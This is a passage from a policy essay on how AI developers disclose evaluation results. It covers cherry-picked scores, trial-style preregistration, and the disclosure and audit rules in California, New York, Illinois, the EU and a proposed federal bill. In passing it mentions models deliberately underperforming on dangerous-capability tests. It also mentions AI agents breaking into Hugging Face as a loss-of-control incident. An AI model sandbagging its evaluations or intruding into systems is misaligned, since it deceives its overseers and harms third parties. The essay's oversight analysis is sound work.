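Every method above checks whether a developer ran a test honestly, but the test may be a poor one. Suppose the 200 tasks all involve programs of a few hundred lines, and the developer uses the 62% score to advertise a model that can maintain a bank's software. The claim is unsupported even if the commitment, the sampled transcripts and the proofs are all valid. An expert has to read the tasks to notice this, which is a reason to show them to an auditor even when a machine has verified the score.

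A test can also understate what a model can do. Developers want high scores on programming tests, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities make a model easier to release. A developer could give the model a poor scaffold, allow it only one attempt or stop it too early. An enclave would then attest a low score that is accurate for that setup, but a criminal with better tools might do much more with the same model. The model may also deliberately underperform. An auditor can look for both problems by improving the scaffold and testing again, which takes skill, time and access to the model.

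Finally, a developer can run many tests and report only the best result, even if every result comes with a perfect attestation. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, which found that one frontier developer had privately tested 27 variants and published the top score.

Medical journals faced the same problem with drug trials. Since 2005, the leading journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling the first patient, so readers can look for trials that never reported a result. AI developers could register each evaluation by posting its fingerprint before they run it. Outsiders would still miss any test that a developer never registered. Enclaves partly solve this for tests that an outside evaluator owns, because the evaluator has to approve every run. It therefore knows how many times the developer has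 taken the test and can publish that number with the score.

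## Who can require developers to disclose

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper that comes without its data. Frontier developers announce their scores on their own websites and need no reviewer's approval. The sixth condition, that someone can refuse a result that lacks its data, is therefore met only if another party controls something developers want and requires disclosure in exchange.

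### Who could take the reviewer's place

| Who | What they can withhold | What they would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | Permission to release a model, or freedom from fines | Whatever the law lists |
| Customers, including governments | Sales | A private audit report or a certificate |
| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Private evidence about risks |
| Investors | Capital | Private evidence about risks and prospects |
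| Conferences and journals | Publication of a paper | Data and scripts that anyone can download |
| Benchmark operators | An official score or a place in a ranking | Transcripts and settings, or the right to run the test themselves |

Customers, insurers and investors can withhold the most money from developers, but they have little reason to demand publication. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether the system is safe for its patients, which it can learn from a confidential report. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to make their AI suppliers carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits. These measures would produce more audits, but not necessarily more public data.

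Conferences want open data but have little power to make a developer disclose it. The company can announce its 62% figure without publishing a paper, and even ICSE lets authors withhold data if they give a reason.

Benchmark operators have some power to require disclosure. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself and decides which results to list, and an operator could refuse to list any score that came without transcripts. But each operator controls only its own test, and a developer that dislikes the terms can quote a different benchmark or a private test. A general requirement would therefore have to come from the law.

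### What California, New York and the EU require

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition does not cover a model's score for repairing ordinary programs.

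Suppose instead that the 200 private tasks test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. When it releases the model, it must also publish "summaries" of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

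The developer could probably comply by reporting that the model completed 62% of a private set of tasks, that the company's danger threshold was 80%, and that an outside group had reviewed the method. This would disclose none of the seven pieces behind the score.

SB 53 also lets developers make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This requirement is similar to METR's redaction statements and has the same gap, since a developer doesn't have to explain what it left out when it first wrote a summary.

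State officials do not get the underlying data either. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, so researchers cannot obtain them by request. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, anonymised and aggregated.

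Under SB 53's incident rule, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Goyal and colleagues point out that the rule did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A developer that measured 62% on the weapons test and deliberately published 42% would break the law. But someone would have to discover the false figure, and the law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

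New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template.

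The EU relies more on its regulator. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what this means in practice.

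### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois adds an auditor. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with annual audits from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, sets out how the audit works:

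1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can forbid note-taking and copying, and make the auditor read documents on its premises.
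3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, on any material deviations and on the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The permitted grounds for redaction are the same as California's.

METR's contracts with Anthropic left such terms to negotiation, and the statute would fix some of them. A developer could not veto the report or redact a passage merely because the information was not public. Anthropic might still have been allowed to remove most of what it removed from METR's November assessment, since details that would help rivals move faster could well count as trade secrets.

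Under the engrossed text, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general receive the redacted report, and even the copy they can request is subject to redactions. But another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected them to have some.

The auditor also checks only whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the 200-task weapons test it had promised, without judging whether the tasks were any good. Akerman loosely compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But investors get the company's accounts along with the auditor's opinion, while readers of AI developers' disclosures get summaries of the test results.

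### The proposed federal law

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, goes further. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no later action in September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

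Like the Illinois law, the bill requires a framework, a report with each new model and an annual compliance audit. Companies that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This organisation would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the company follows them. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The report would have to describe any material limits on what the organisation was allowed to see.

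The bill allows redaction on wider grounds than California does, because it also covers a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could use this to hide how its safeguards work, which outside experts often need to know to judge them. It would still have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacted. But the audit clause mentions only a redacted copy for the Under Secretary, so the bill is inconsistent about whether the government sees the full compliance audit.

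A developer could also postpone its public report if it released a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary got the report by the time of release.

| Rule | What the public gets | What only an authority or auditor gets | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets; information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect |
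| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Based on the same template as California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Unredacted documents for the auditor; incident reports within 72 hours | The same as in California |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Detailed model reports for the AI Office; "appropriate" access for evaluators | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
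| FRONTIER Act, proposed | As in Illinois | Unredacted copies and half-yearly assessments for the Under Secretary | As in California, plus risk-prevention mechanisms |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish task items, transcripts, a grader or an analysis script. Under these laws, a developer publishes a summary and has to justify only what it cuts from that summary, whereas authors in software engineering are expected to share their data and scripts or justify withholding them.

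Under the federal bill and the Illinois text, a large developer could not legally develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement. Under the federal bill, the statement would contain the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, but nothing about its evaluations. ESEM similarly requires a statement about a paper's data but does not require the data itself.

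The federal bill would give the Secretary of Commerce one much stronger power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with renewals. The Secretary would have to find that the model was dangerous, so missing evidence alone would not justify a suspension.

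### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives reports from all three.

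The reports therefore go to the board, and press accounts mention no duty to publish them. The accord could still increase access for auditors, particularly at xAI, which did not take part in METR's four-company pilot. But nobody can enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

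The voluntary safety pact between Trump and AI CEOs leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said it was unwise to put so much faith in self-policing.

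The federal government has a separate voluntary scheme under which it reviews frontier models. The White House announced in August that the scheme was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Software engineering conferences, by contrast, publish the rules they use to judge papers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies at the meeting where the industry agreed to the scheme, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

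### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' disclosure out of 100, with one point for each yes-or-no question about how a company builds its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged about 41 points, down from an average of 58 in 2024. The questions and the set of companies also changed between the two editions, so the drop doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive.

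IBM got 95 points on the index. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Every question counts equally, so a company can score well even if outsiders can't rerun its tests. The AI company Writer, for example, came second with 72 points without publishing the code and prompts for its capability tests. The index predates SB 53, so it cannot show whether that law has made developers more open.

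Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 of these cards to the organisations behind them. It classes 68% as internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few outside groups appear in different developers' cards, and developers sometimes fund the groups that help evaluate their models.

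This count relies on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose, so it may miss some outside work and some financial ties. It also doesn't measure quality, since an internal test can be better than an external one. But by this count, the company that benefits from a good result also produced that result in about two-thirds of the evaluations in system cards.

### Whether companies respond to outside findings

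Disclosure is more useful if someone acts on what it reveals. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation groups, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They then narrowed these down:

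- 211 findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no adequate public response.

To count as responding, a company had to document a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credit the outside finding for it. A company that fixed the problem without saying so would count as not responding, and so would one that had good reason to think the finding was wrong. The 86% is therefore better evidence of how openly companies respond than of how often they fix problems. Outsiders cannot tell an undisclosed fix from no fix, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the evaluations.

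Casper and his co-authors found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action. An editor can hold back a paper until its authors answer a reviewer's objection, but an outside evaluator who finds a serious fault in a model usually has no such power, even after publishing all the evidence. The researchers conclude that formal rules for response and follow-up, like those for food, drugs or aviation, could make companies respond more consistently.

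### The case against mandatory disclosure

Compulsory audits can become a formality. An Illinois developer could write a vague framework, follow it exactly and pass every audit. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list this among the main dangers. They propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company picked. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and letting the Under Secretary revoke a verification organisation's licence.

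A duty to publish results could also discourage testing. Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and saves it $3 million on average by finding problems before release. Without a duty to publish, the developer gains $2 million on average by running the test. Now suppose the test has a 10% chance of a bad result, and publishing a bad result would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. The expected loss from publication is $5 million, so a developer that had to publish would lose $3 million on average by running the test.

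The law can remove this incentive by requiring developers to run the test as well as disclose the result. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. After four days at the maximum fine, skipping the test in the example would cost more than running it. The developer could still choose a test that was unlikely to find anything, so someone also has to judge whether the tests are adequate.

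Another option is to require developers to send some results only to an authority, as California does for risks from internal use. Companies may be more candid in a confidential report because a bad result would not reduce their sales. But nobody outside the authority can check the report, and the authority may see only a summary.

Another objection is that disclosure requirements burden companies, especially smaller ones. Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Supporters usually reply that the heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describes its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

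An audit is a small expense for companies of that size. Brundage and colleagues price a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which is 0.06% to 0.12% of annual revenue for a firm just reaching California's $500 million threshold. A legal compliance audit might cost more or less, and it would also take staff time.

Companies have a stronger complaint about duplication, because they may soon have to prepare similar but not identical documents for three states and the EU. Under SB 53, complying with an equivalent federal rule can satisfy the incident reporting requirement. The FRONTIER Act would go further by barring states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A single federal standard would be simpler for developers, but states could no longer require more disclosure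 than Congress did.

Exempting firms with low revenue also leaves a gap, since a company with few customers can train a model capable enough to be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027.
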